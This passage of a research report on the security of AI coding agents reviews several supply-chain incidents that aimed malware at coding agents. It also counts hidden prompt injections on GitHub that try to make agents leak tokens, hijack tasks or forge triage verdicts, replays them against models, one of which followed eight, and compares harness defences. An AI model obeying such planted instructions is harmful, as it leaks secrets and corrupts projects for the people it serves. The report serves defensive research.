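The Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, had nearly a million installs. On 13 July 2025, an outsider added data-wiping code, including a prompt for the assistant, to the extension's public repository, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. The outsider had obtained a GitHub token with overly broad permissions. The next release automatically included the code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that the malicious code reached users but says a syntax error stopped it from running. The attacker didn't need Amazon Q to do this kind of damage, because code that can start an agent on someone's computer can usually delete files there directly.

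On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, which remained on npm for four hours. According to the project's post-mortem, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the malware searched users' machines for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools installed there, and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, identify the tools as Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q.

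An attacker might prefer to search with an agent because it can recognise a valuable file in an unexpected place, and because a malware scanner may detect only a trusted program starting up. But the agent may refuse. The post-mortem doesn't report how often the agents complied or whether they found anything that the rest of the malware missed. The attackers also stole GitHub tokens in the first wave, as ordinary malware has done for years. Two days later, they used those tokens to make victims' private repositories public, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*.

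Attackers got into Nx much as they probably got into Cline, but without a language model. One of Nx's automated jobs checked pull request titles and put each one inside a shell command, so a stranger could write a title that the shell would run. As with SQL injection, developers can fix this flaw completely by passing the title as data. Cline's job passed an issue's title to a language model, where no such fix is possible, so Cline had to remove the agent or its shell. Nx now requires approval before an outside contributor's pull request can start any job, and a person must confirm each release.

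The malware in the Trivy extension relied more heavily on AI coding agents and might have achieved little on a machine without one. Trivy is a security scanner from Aqua Security, and its editor extension was available on OpenVSX, an extension marketplace. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that version 1.8.12 contained code designed to make a local coding agent collect sensitive information and send it out. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) adds that the code tried several AI tools in turn and that the attacker refined it in version 1.8.13, although the NVD entry says only version 1.8.12 was affected.

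However, the attackers did not get into Trivy through an agent. Aqua Security (2026) traces the attack to a misconfigured GitHub workflow in late February. The blogger Robert reproduces the maintainers' audit log, which shows use of a stolen access token from 27 February. On 19 March, the attackers published malicious versions of the scanner itself.

#### Agents and their users as targets

The postmark-mcp package looked like an official MCP server for Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. Its first 15 versions worked as advertised, but the next one secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside server. Postmark confirmed this and said it had nothing to do with the package. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the package first appeared on 15 September 2025 and the malicious version followed two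 days later, so the 15 harmless versions made the package look more established than it was. Paubox reports that it was downloaded 1,643 times before its removal, but nobody has published a count of the people whose emails it copied.

The agent in this case did what its user asked and sent an email. No text misled the model, and a better model would have made no difference. The attacker could have stolen the same messages by hiding the same change in an ordinary email library. The attacker benefited from MCP because developers were looking for a new kind of tool and Postmark had not yet published its own server on npm.

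On 29 May 2026, an attacker inserted malware into packages for one of Red Hat's websites, using a developer's GitHub account that had been taken over through a malicious editor extension. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) lists 32 affected packages and says that the attacker also altered configuration files to infect other developers who opened the projects. Red Hat found no affected products of its own. The bulletin doesn't name the configuration files, but the security company Deepwatch reports that this malware adds commands to the settings of Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and other agents, which the harness then runs automatically.

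As with GitSpawn, such a command can run without the model reading anything. Deepwatch found that the malware also changed Visual Studio Code's settings, build files and GitHub workflows, so it could spread among developers who had never used an agent. But each agent a developer installs gives this kind of malware another place to hide, so someone cleaning up an infected project has to check all of them.

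### What a handful of incidents can show

These cases show that attackers outside the laboratory have tried to use agents and have sometimes succeeded. They also show which controls failed, often in more detail than an experiment could. For example, Cline's staff deleted the wrong token, a mistake no one would have predicted from a benchmark. But we can't tell from these cases how often such attacks happen, because only certain kinds become public.

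All six attacks involved a release on a public registry or marketplace, where security companies inspect new versions and anyone can compare one version with the next. The public can't see when an agent in a private company's CI pipeline sends a password to an attacker or produces a corrupted code review. Several attackers also made themselves easy to notice. The Nx malware uploaded stolen data to public repositories. The person who attacked Amazon Q contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater", according to BeyondMachines.

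This selection can have a large effect. Suppose investigators discover nine in ten attacks that involve a public release, but only one in 20 that quietly steal a credential. If they know of nine public attacks and one quiet one, there were probably about ten public attacks and 20 quiet ones. The quiet attacks would be twice as common, even though they make up only a tenth of the known cases.

It is also unclear how many workflows to compare with the one probable entry through an agent. Isbarov and colleagues found that about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub used Anthropic's action by September 2026, but only a few of those are exposed. At the rate that Wang and colleagues found, 13 in 5,212, about 76 would be exposed. One known compromise among 76 exposed workflows would be much more worrying than one among 30,300, and there may be other compromises that nobody has noticed or reported.

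Post-mortems are the best available sources because the people who write them can see the logs, but those people may be wrong or have reasons to play down the harm. Six days before the unauthorised release, Cline wrongly told Khan that its old credentials no longer worked. In its first bulletin on Amazon Q, AWS said that someone had "attempted" a change and that no users were affected. Only later did it acknowledge that it had distributed the code. Both companies corrected themselves, but a smaller organisation might never publish anything.

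None of the six incidents began after May 2026, but this is weak evidence that attacks have become less common. Investigations take time, and Red Hat last updated its bulletin about five weeks after the attack. In August, Amazon warned that attackers were "beginning to probe AI-based code systems", as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*. Security companies have since described several large campaigns against GitHub projects, but such reports often show only that someone attempted an attack. In one campaign, the company Radware found evidence that the attacker's commands had run in just two cases and couldn't tell whether any code had changed, according to Owen's (2026) summary in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*.

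## A count of instructions to agents hidden on GitHub

The six incidents became public because someone noticed a malicious release. Anyone can read the issues and pull requests on public projects, so researchers can also count attacks that failed or that nobody noticed. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, along with the READMEs of two million popular repositories, for text that GitHub doesn't display to people but that an agent receives. They found 2,281 issues, pull requests and comments with hidden text meant for AI agents, and only 43 of these were attacks. Both researchers work at Radware, a security company, so they had no commercial reason to play the threat down.

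### From 143 million items to 2,281

About two thirds of the material was a complete collection of the public issues and pull requests opened between June and September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which added comments and went back to August 2025. The archive has large gaps (in August 2026, it held about 2% as many issues as the complete collection), so the study undercounts comments and older attacks.

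The researchers tried the obvious method, searching one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases common in prompt injections. After they set aside the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false alarms. Some were ordinary English, and others came from people discussing or testing injections. An attacker could also evade the search by choosing different words.

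They therefore looked for hidden text of any kind. In issues, pull requests and comments, they searched for HTML comments. A program removed routine notes left by known bots. A fast language model then flagged anything that might be an instruction to an agent, and a stronger model re-examined the flagged text.

| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
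| Contain hidden text, apart from routine bot notes | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by the fast model | 34,448 |
| Confirmed by the stronger model | 13,141 |
| Left after the removal of template text | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by people | 2,281 |

Templates accounted for 60% of what the stronger model confirmed. Many projects provide a template for new issues or pull requests, which GitHub copies into each new one. Projects often put guidance in HTML comments so that it disappears from view once a contributor has filled in the form. A program can misclassify this guidance as text the contributor has hidden.

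The researchers collected every version of the projects' templates since August 2025 and compared them with the hidden text. Two texts matched if they were the same apart from case, punctuation and spacing, if one contained the other and was no more than twice as long, or if at least 85% of the different words in the two combined appeared in both. For example, two texts with 20 different words each would match if they shared 19 words (19 of 21 in total, or 90%) but not if they shared 18 (18 of 22, or 82%).

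This check removed 7,890 items. Some contained real instructions to agents, such as a request that they identify themselves, but the project had written the instruction once in a template and GitHub had copied it into each pull request. Without the check, the study would have counted the instruction once per pull request and attributed it to each contributor. The researchers didn't discard all repeated text, because an attacker may post the same text in many places.

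They then read all 5,251 remaining items. They counted text as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's or project's interests, so the same words could be a setting or an attack. For example, a project may tell its own triage agent to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking the project. They did not count owners testing their own agents, or harmless probes clearly labelled as tests.

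The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of these items as attacks, but the researchers confirmed only 32 (3%). They rejected 830 entirely. Another 101 were projects' notes to their own agents, which can sound like attacks because they contain orders, and the other 56 steered or restricted agents without attacking anyone. The model had the title, the hidden text and the repository's name, but not the visible part of the issue or the project's code, so it often lacked the information needed to identify whose agent the text was for. Counting attacks by the model's labels alone would have given about 24 times as many as the researchers found.

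The models also gave 11 of the 43 attacks too mild a label, and the researchers caught these only because they read everything that was left. Nobody read the nearly 4.9 million items that the fast model had dismissed. If it overlooked one attack in every 100,000 of those, the study missed about 49 attacks, more than it found.

### What people hide, and why

| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Share | Typical example |
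|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims a task so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Defending against agents | 345 | 15% | A project keeps agents out of a section that a person must complete |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | An outsider tries to obtain a triage agent's access token |

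In the largest group, hidden comments serve as a shared notepad for agents that have no other common memory. The researchers had not expected this use and added it to their categories only during the review. In one system, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the discussion, and the earliest claim wins. This use grew from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026. It is still concentrated, with five projects producing 56% of these findings. The typical repository that does this has a single star, GitHub's equivalent of a "like".

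Most of the defensive text was written to steer agents. Only 4% of it was a trap, such as a request to add certain symbols to the title, which would reveal that an agent had written the contribution. Much of the steering text adjusted the language, tone or format of a team's own AI reviewer. About a tenth of it was plans for an agent, hidden from the people reviewing the same change. These plans are probably harmless, but they mean the person and the agent read different documents.

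The READMEs of 107 repositories also contained hidden text for agents, and four of these were attacks. The four contained only two distinct texts, each found in a project and a renamed copy of it. One was meant to make visitors' agents buy a digital token. The other told coding agents to complete a long setup process without asking the user to confirm anything, though whoever wrote it may have carelessly meant this as a convenience rather than acted out of malice.

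Nakibly and Babo also scanned 250,000 READMEs from repositories created in one week of October to see whether attackers prefer obscure projects. They found no attacks, which they take as support for their view that attackers don't operate in such projects. The support is weak, because at the rate found in popular READMEs (four in two million), a sample of that size would contain only 0.5 attacks on average.

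### The 43 attacks

Nineteen of the attacks (44%) tried to steal secrets, such as access tokens. Sixteen (37%) tried to hijack the agent for some other job, and eight (19%) tried to forge its verdict, for instance by getting a triage agent to report that an issue had already passed review.

The most elaborate theft attempt was in an ordinary-looking bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project. The report contained hidden instructions for the agent that checks for duplicate issues to copy the job's GitHub token, in disguised form, to a place from which a later step might publish it. One hijacking attempt needed no technical knowledge. The owner of a small chat game had a coding agent build features that players requested, and one player asked for a feature that included a hidden reward for that player, to be kept secret during review.

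One account made 11 of the 16 hijacking attempts by posting the same bait issue in 11 of its own repositories. The issue asked any agent that came to fix the problem to star the account's projects first, which is closer to spam than to theft. Of the remaining attacks, 59% aimed at secrets, 25% at verdicts and 16% at hijacking.

In 24 cases (56%), the text addressed a particular agent the project ran, usually one that sorted issues. Nineteen attacks (44%) were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers must have studied the project's workflow files.

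Some of these attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and several targeted projects that pay bug bounties. Among the accounts that still exist, the median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years, so few were throwaways. The study counts these cases as attacks because the services can receive real secrets, and a project can't tell from an issue what its author would do with those secrets. This rule is reasonable for measuring exposure, but it means the 43 can't be read as a count of criminals.

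On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Eight had disappeared. The bait account had deleted seven of them, and a targeted project had removed the other. Maintainers had closed some of the remaining issues, but closing an issue leaves its text in place. A triage agent may never look at an old issue again, but an agent searching for duplicates or a developer's agent looking up past bugs could still read it.

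### Why one in 3.3 million is a poor guide

If 43 of 142.7 million items are attacks, the average is about one in 3.3 million. That average would apply to any given project only if attackers picked projects at random, in proportion to how many items they receive. In that case, a project that receives 1,000 issues and pull requests a year could expect an attack about once in 3,300 years.

Gemini CLI received four of the attacks between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the first and last attacks are about 7,300 numbers apart. At the average rate, 7,300 items would contain 0.002 attacks, but the project received one for roughly every 1,800 items. Measuring from the first attack to the last exaggerates the rate, but not nearly enough to explain a difference of more than a thousandfold.

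Issues that no agent reads also lower the average. If agents read only one item in 100, and those items included all the attacks, about one in 33,000 of the items they read would be an attack. Nobody has measured the true share.

Small projects can be attacked too. Of the 25 attacked repositories that still exist, twelve have fewer than ten stars, although some of these belong to the bait account. A maintainer would learn more about their own risk from checking whether strangers can start an agent and what that agent can access than from the average for all of GitHub.

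### Replaying the attacks

To test whether the attacks could work, the researchers gave all 43 to five models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in 2026. Each model played the type of agent the attack targeted and could call four imitation tools: run a command, read a file, add labels and post a comment. The researchers recorded what the model tried to do without executing anything. They also repeated each test with the HTML comments removed, and counted an action as compliance only if the model did not take it in the second test.

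| Model | Followed the attack | Pointed out the attack | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed 19% of the attacks, one of them only in part. It complied with four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of its eight failures occurred when it was acting as a triage agent. Failures in that role matter because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has a good reason to choose a cheap, fast model.

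Opus never followed an attack's instructions, but it gave no answer in about half the runs. Giving no answer protects the project's secrets but leaves the issue unsorted, so an outsider who only wanted to disrupt triage might still succeed.

Each model faced each attack only once, and a run ended after the model's first response, so an attack that needed several steps might have got further in practice. Zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 7%, and the uncertainty is larger still because eleven of the attempts were near-copies. A real project's harness might also add protections or remove them. The 19% is far below the highest laboratory rates for tampered rule files, but those experiments used other models and a different attack route.

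Luna was also the fast model that screened hidden text for the census. The researchers marked the text as data and told Luna not to follow any instructions in it, but the count would still have missed any attack that got Luna to report nothing.

### The cost of removing hidden comments

No model followed an attack once the HTML comments were removed. This was nearly guaranteed, since the attacks were in the comments, but it confirms that a simple filter would have stopped these particular attacks.

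GitHub already uses such a filter to remove HTML comments from the issues and pull request comments it passes to its Copilot cloud agent. The agent also doesn't receive comments by people without write access. An attacker who knows about the filter can put the instruction in visible text instead, as Noma's researchers did when they disguised theirs as a request from a sales executive.

Removing every hidden comment would also remove the other 98% of the findings. Without them, two agents might start the same task because neither could see that the other had claimed it, and an AI reviewer would lose its language setting. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author, so that an agent receives hidden text from the project's members and bots but not from outsiders.

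When an outsider opens a pull request, GitHub inserts the project's template under the outsider's name, so the filter would have to recognise template text to keep it. The filter would also let through text from a repository's owner. Thirteen of the 43 attacks, including the eleven bait issues, came from the owner's account, and an agent visiting such a repository shouldn't trust its owner.

### Notes that an outsider could imitate

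The notes that projects leave for their own agents create a further risk, because anyone who can comment can copy them. The study found 47 notes in ten projects recording that a change was approved or ready to merge, or that a check had been bypassed. If the agent or script that reads such a note doesn't verify who wrote it, an outsider could approve a change by posting a copy.

A better model would not always help, because in 533 of the 1,519 findings an ordinary script reads the note, often to decide which agent gets a task. A script that checks only the format will accept any forgery that matches it.

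The researchers did not examine whether the projects check authorship, so it is unknown how many of these notes an outsider could forge successfully. They found no attack that copied a project's real format. The closest was a false note to a Microsoft project's triage agent, in a format the attacker had invented. Projects can avoid the problem by recording approvals as something only maintainers can set, such as a restricted label or the status of a required check.

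### Attacks the count leaves out

The census covers only hidden text, so it leaves out instructions in titles or in the visible part of an issue. It would have missed Comment and Control, which worked through a pull request's title. The search also excluded commit messages, source code and rule files, and with them the route that worked best in the live tests by Isbarov and colleagues. The number of attempts to mislead agents on GitHub is therefore higher than 43, but the study gives no basis for estimating how much higher.

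The search also left out other ways of hiding text in issues, including the invisible characters used in the Rules File Backdoor. Nakibly and Babo argue that this made little difference, because HTML comments accounted for 105 of the 107 README findings. But maintainers wrote nearly all of that README text for harmless purposes, and attackers filing issues may hide text in other ways.

### A comparison with the open web

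In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and colleagues (2026) counted similar instructions on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses for known phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections, or about ten per million addresses. They found 3,312 more through internet-wide scanning services. The rate of ten per million measures something different from the GitHub study's 16 findings per million, because the GitHub study searched for concealment rather than known phrases.

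The purposes of injections on GitHub and on the web differ more clearly. More than half of those on the web were meant to disrupt AI systems, typically by asking for nonsense, and many others were meant to protect a site's content or identify bots. Only 13 of the 15,387 were meant to extract data. When Google scanned the web, it also found mostly pranks, search promotion and attempts to deter agents, although its detections of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. On GitHub, 19 of 2,281 findings targeted secrets, about ten times the share on the web. This is probably because most web injections are written for programs that collect or summarise pages, whereas an agent in a project's automated jobs often holds a token worth stealing.

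## Trials of defences

When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 hidden attacks from GitHub, four of the five models followed none of them. A filter that removes hidden comments would have protected the fifth. Some people who design defences would train models until misleading text almost never works, while others assume that it will sometimes work and limit what the agent can do when it does.

### The case for each approach

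Developers who switch to a model trained to resist injected instructions are safer from attacks in READMEs, issues, tool descriptions and web pages. They don't have to change any settings, and the agent keeps all its abilities. Such training also helps when an attacker misuses a permission that the task requires, as with the corrupted code reviews in GitInject, where the agent's job was to write the review.

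Companies can also automate the search for weaknesses. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models, and tried it on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. A company with such a tool can train its next model on the attacks before criminals discover them.

The case for restricting what an agent can access starts from David C's argument that a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. If that is right, training makes failures rarer without eliminating them, and an attacker who fails can reword the text and try again. A limit enforced outside the model does not depend on the wording. For example, an agent with no access to a credential cannot be tricked into revealing it. Such limits can also reduce the damage from a malicious package.

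Vendors both make models more resistant to attacks and restrict what agents can do, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the restrictions are worth the abilities developers lose. If models resisted nearly every attack, restrictions would add little protection. Trials therefore need to measure how often current models fail against a persistent attacker and how much useful work the restrictions prevent.

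### How often models give way

AI companies publish test results for new models in system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, includes tests in which an adaptive attacker targeted coding tasks. According to a summary of the card by the agency Digital Applied (2026), the attack success rate was 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by the company Gray Swan.

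*When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) compares coding with computer desktop tasks for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's tests mix untrusted material from emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The October results come from 鲍's Chinese-language article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, which gives the share of attacks resisted. The table converts these shares to attack success rates.

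| Model | Date | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | February 2026 | Desktop tasks, one attempt | About 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | February 2026 | Desktop tasks, 200 attempts | Nearly 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
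| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Indirect injection, mixed sources | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | Indirect injection, mixed sources | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Indirect injection | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | October 2026 | Indirect injection | 4.20% |

These rates are far below those in most of the laboratory experiments on tampered files, and they are the best evidence for the training approach. How reassuring they are depends on how they were calculated. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, an attacker who makes 200 attempts almost always fails. If it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, and attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, that attacker has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

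The second calculation is probably too pessimistic, because attempts are not independent. On desktop tasks, about 18% of single attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded. If each new attempt had that same chance, the chance of at least one success would have reached nearly 80% after about eight attempts, but it took 200. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others. Still, the increase is large, and an attacker who can file issues for free has little reason to stop after one.

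The table is also a poor guide to progress. Opus 4.6 had no failures on coding in February, yet the newer Opus 4.8 has a failure rate of 2.09%. Resistance may have got worse, but it is more likely that the test got harder, because companies keep improving their attacks. OpenAI's figures are similarly odd, since they imply that Sol improved and Luna got worse if the August and October tests were the same.

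A vendor's figures also don't necessarily predict how a model will do elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate of the three GPT-5.6 models on OpenAI's indirect tests, slightly below Terra's 3.32%. In the replay of attacks from GitHub, Luna followed eight of 43 and Terra followed none. The replay was small and used imitation tools, but its attacks were ones people had actually posted. A project that relied only on OpenAI's average to choose a model for sorting issues would have chosen wrongly.

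Newer models than these are already out. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) records the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eight days later. Newer models may well resist more attacks, but GPT-Red's results give reason for caution about any measure of resistance, because human testers alone can miss many attacks. They found working attacks in fewer than one sixth as many scenarios as the automated attacker did.

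### Forty harnesses and their settings

The most thorough test of restrictions is HarnessSecurity-Bench, from October 2026. Zhu and colleagues first examined 40 coding agent harnesses, 27 of which they classed as open-source, and identified ten security mechanisms. Two researchers and three language models independently rated every mechanism in every harness, using documentation and, where available, source code. They had to justify each rating, and a third researcher helped settle the 18 cases without a majority.

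Of the 400 combinations, they confirmed that 205 exist and 83 do not, and could not settle the other 112. Of those that exist, 109 are off by default.

Of the 109 cases in which a mechanism is off by default, 56 do not suggest carelessness by the vendors. Auto-approve, one of the ten mechanisms, accounts for 26, and leaving it off is safer because it removes a protection. Read-only mode accounts for another 30, and a coding agent that could not edit files by default would be of little use. Without these two mechanisms, 53 of 144 confirmed cases (37%) are off by default, which is no longer a majority but is still enough that a developer should check.

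The 112 unsettled cases may be the bigger problem. They include 69 of the 130 ratings for closed-source products, whose customers can't easily find out which protections the products have. For all 13 closed-source harnesses, Zhu and colleagues could not establish whether a filter screens text for prompt injection.

### What happened when they changed the settings

The researchers then tested nine of the mechanisms in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, GitHub Copilot and gptme, an open-source agent. All six ran the same model, GLM-5.2, so that differences between them would come from the harness. They wrote 23 programming tasks and planted misleading material in each project or in the services it used. In one task, the agent had to build a scheduler that retries failed jobs, and the project's maintenance notes presented an unauthorised deletion as a necessary part of the repair.

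For each task, one set of automatic checks tested whether the agent had done what the user asked, and another tested whether specific harmful effects had occurred, such as a deleted file or data arriving at an outside server. The researchers ran each task ten times in each harness with the mechanism on and, where the product allowed it, ten times with it off, for 2,500 trials in all. The table includes only harnesses tested both ways.

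| Mechanism | Harnesses | Harmful effects, off | Harmful effects, on | Useful work, off | Useful work, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 6 | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| List of permitted commands | 6 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Permissions for MCP tools | 6 | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
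| Limits on file locations | 4 | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Injection filter | 1 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

#### Auto-approve

Turning on auto-approve, which let the agent's requests through without review, made the largest difference and more than tripled harmful effects. When it was off, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviewed the requests in place of a person.

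The effect of review on harm and useful work depended heavily on the harness. In Gemini CLI, review allowed 3.3% of the harmful effects, compared with 100% under auto-approve, and useful work fell by 2.3 points. In Qwen Code, it prevented every harmful effect, but the agent passed half of its useful checks, compared with 94.6% under auto-approve. In Codex, 81.7% of the harmful effects still happened with the reviewer in place, so turning off auto-approve did little to prevent harm.

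A human reviewer could do better or worse than the model. Anthropic reports that users approve nearly all permission prompts, and a user who approved malicious requests as readily would get a result closer to 95.6% than to 29.2%. The test is therefore more direct evidence for the kind of automatic review that Anthropic and OpenAI now offer than for asking the user.

#### Network isolation

Cutting off the network nearly eliminated the harmful effects, most of which in this trial involved sending something out. It also reduced useful work by 24.5 percentage points, but 161 of the 162 lost checks were for steps that needed the network. Agents passed 436 of the 480 checks on the code itself, down from 437.

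In one task, the agent had to download a package to repair a project's dependencies, but installing it also triggered a hidden message to the attacker. Turning off the network blocked both the message and the download that the repair required. A task that needs no downloads would lose almost nothing from isolation. Allowing access only to the package registry might have let the installation succeed while still blocking the message, though these results don't establish that.

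#### Lists of commands

Restricting agents to a list of permitted commands halved the harmful effects on average and barely affected useful work. The rate of harmful effects fell to 18.3% in Qwen Code and 23.3% in Claude Code, but stayed at 95.0% in gptme. Even in the better harnesses, an agent could sometimes reach a forbidden action through a permitted command. In one such Qwen Code run, the agent also finished the user's task. In another run, it finished the task without the harmful step, so the step was unnecessary.

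The list of forbidden commands did even better, and it also improved the agent's useful work. Some attacks had made the agent copy a signing key, a credential that proves who published a program, into the report the user had asked for, which made the report fail its checks. Blocking the copy let the report pass.

The two tests used different tasks and attacks, so they don't show that forbidding commands works better than permitting them. A list of forbidden commands covers only what its writer anticipated. Even with a built-in list that users can't switch off, gptme still let 40.0% of the harmful effects occur, about the same as the other harnesses with no list.

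#### Limits on files and project trust

The average result for limits on file locations is also misleading, because their effect varied widely between products. The limits reduced the rate of harmful effects from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme. In Claude Code the rate was 97.5% with or without them, and in Qwen Code it fell only from 92.5% to 90%. Protection that looks the same can work in one product and fail in another, so a developer cannot rely on the name of a setting.

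Marking the project as untrusted, which restricts what the harness accepts from the repository, reduced harmful effects from 75.3% to 40.3%. Much of the drop came from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in an untrusted project and so prevented both the attacks and any useful work. The other four harnesses kept their full score for useful work, and their harmful effects fell from 75.8% to 50.4%, with each at or just above 50%. The restrictions most likely blocked certain attacks almost every time and had no effect on the rest, some of which came from outside the repository.

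#### The injection filter

Only gptme had a filter for injected instructions that the researchers could switch on and off. The filter looks for known patterns in tool output and adds a warning when it finds one. Switching it on reduced harmful effects from 16 of 60 to 14 of 60, a difference that could easily be chance. The planted text read like ordinary project procedure, so the filter had little to recognise. This supports Willison's doubt that a classifier would notice a malicious step in a package's documentation, although a classifier that judges the agent's actions, as Anthropic's does, has more information to use than one that searches for phrases.

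### What the percentages leave out

The attack figures measure the share of possible harmful effects that occurred, not the chance that a run goes wrong. Suppose ten runs each have five possible harmful effects. If exactly one happens in each run, the rate is 20% and every run was compromised. The rate is also 20% if all five happen in two runs and none in the other eight, a result a user would much prefer.

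Some tasks also count for more than others. The auto-approve test has two tasks with six attack checks in total, and five of those belong to the scheduler task, so the 95.6% largely reflects one task repeated many times. Most of the other mechanisms were also tested on only two tasks, and each mechanism had different tasks, so readers can't use the table to rank them.

Using a single model was a sensible way to compare harnesses, but it didn't measure the rates for Claude Code or Codex as people normally use them, with models from Anthropic or OpenAI. GLM-5.2 produced 98.1% of the harmful effects in one test when nothing stopped it. A model that ignored most of the planted text would start from a much lower rate, so the restrictions would have less to prevent. The two camps most need evidence on how much protection a restriction adds when the model is already resistant, and this benchmark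 doesn't provide it.

The attacks stayed the same when the settings changed, but an attacker who knew that a project used a particular restriction might choose a different aim. The results in the "on" columns are therefore closer to a best case. Fixed lists of attacks similarly made the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested look better than they were.

### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

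The settings in HarnessSecurity-Bench limit what an agent can do after it has read the attacker's text. Privilege separation aims to keep that text away from any model that can act. Willison described an early version, the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. In this pattern, one model reads untrusted material but cannot run anything. A second model takes the actions without ever seeing that material. An ordinary program carries results between the two without showing their contents to the second model.

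This is the strictest form of restriction, and it can make an agent useless for programming. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 232 real bug reports from a standard benchmark. Each report contained an added instruction to write a secret code to a file or delete an existing file. Without a defence, GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out the planted instruction 97.0% of the time. With nothing passing between the two models, no attack succeeded, but the agent fixed no bugs because the model doing the repairs could not find out what was broken.

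A less severe design, CaMeL, has a trusted model write a plan before any untrusted content arrives, then restricts the agent to that plan. When Hu and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a simulator of office work, it stopped every attack but completed only 30.9% of tasks, half as many as the undefended agent. They allowed it fewer retries than its designers did, but the designers had also reported a completion rate of only about 35%. Planning ahead suits a request such as paying a known bill, but fixing a bug usually requires seeing what fails before deciding what to do next.

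In Twin Agent, the reading agent follows the acting agent's progress and may send it a hint of at most 100 characters at each step, enough to name the faulty function. A detector screens each hint. With this defence, the agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, three more bugs than without it, and none of the attacks worked. It cost about twice as much to run.

The design relies on the observation that attackers need long passages to mislead the strongest current models. Hu and colleagues tested the design with an automated attacker that had information about how the system worked. The attacker took over the reading agent every time, as they expected, and the acting agent then carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 tasks (4.7%). They repeated each of those 11 tasks five times without another failure, and they describe the original failures as random.

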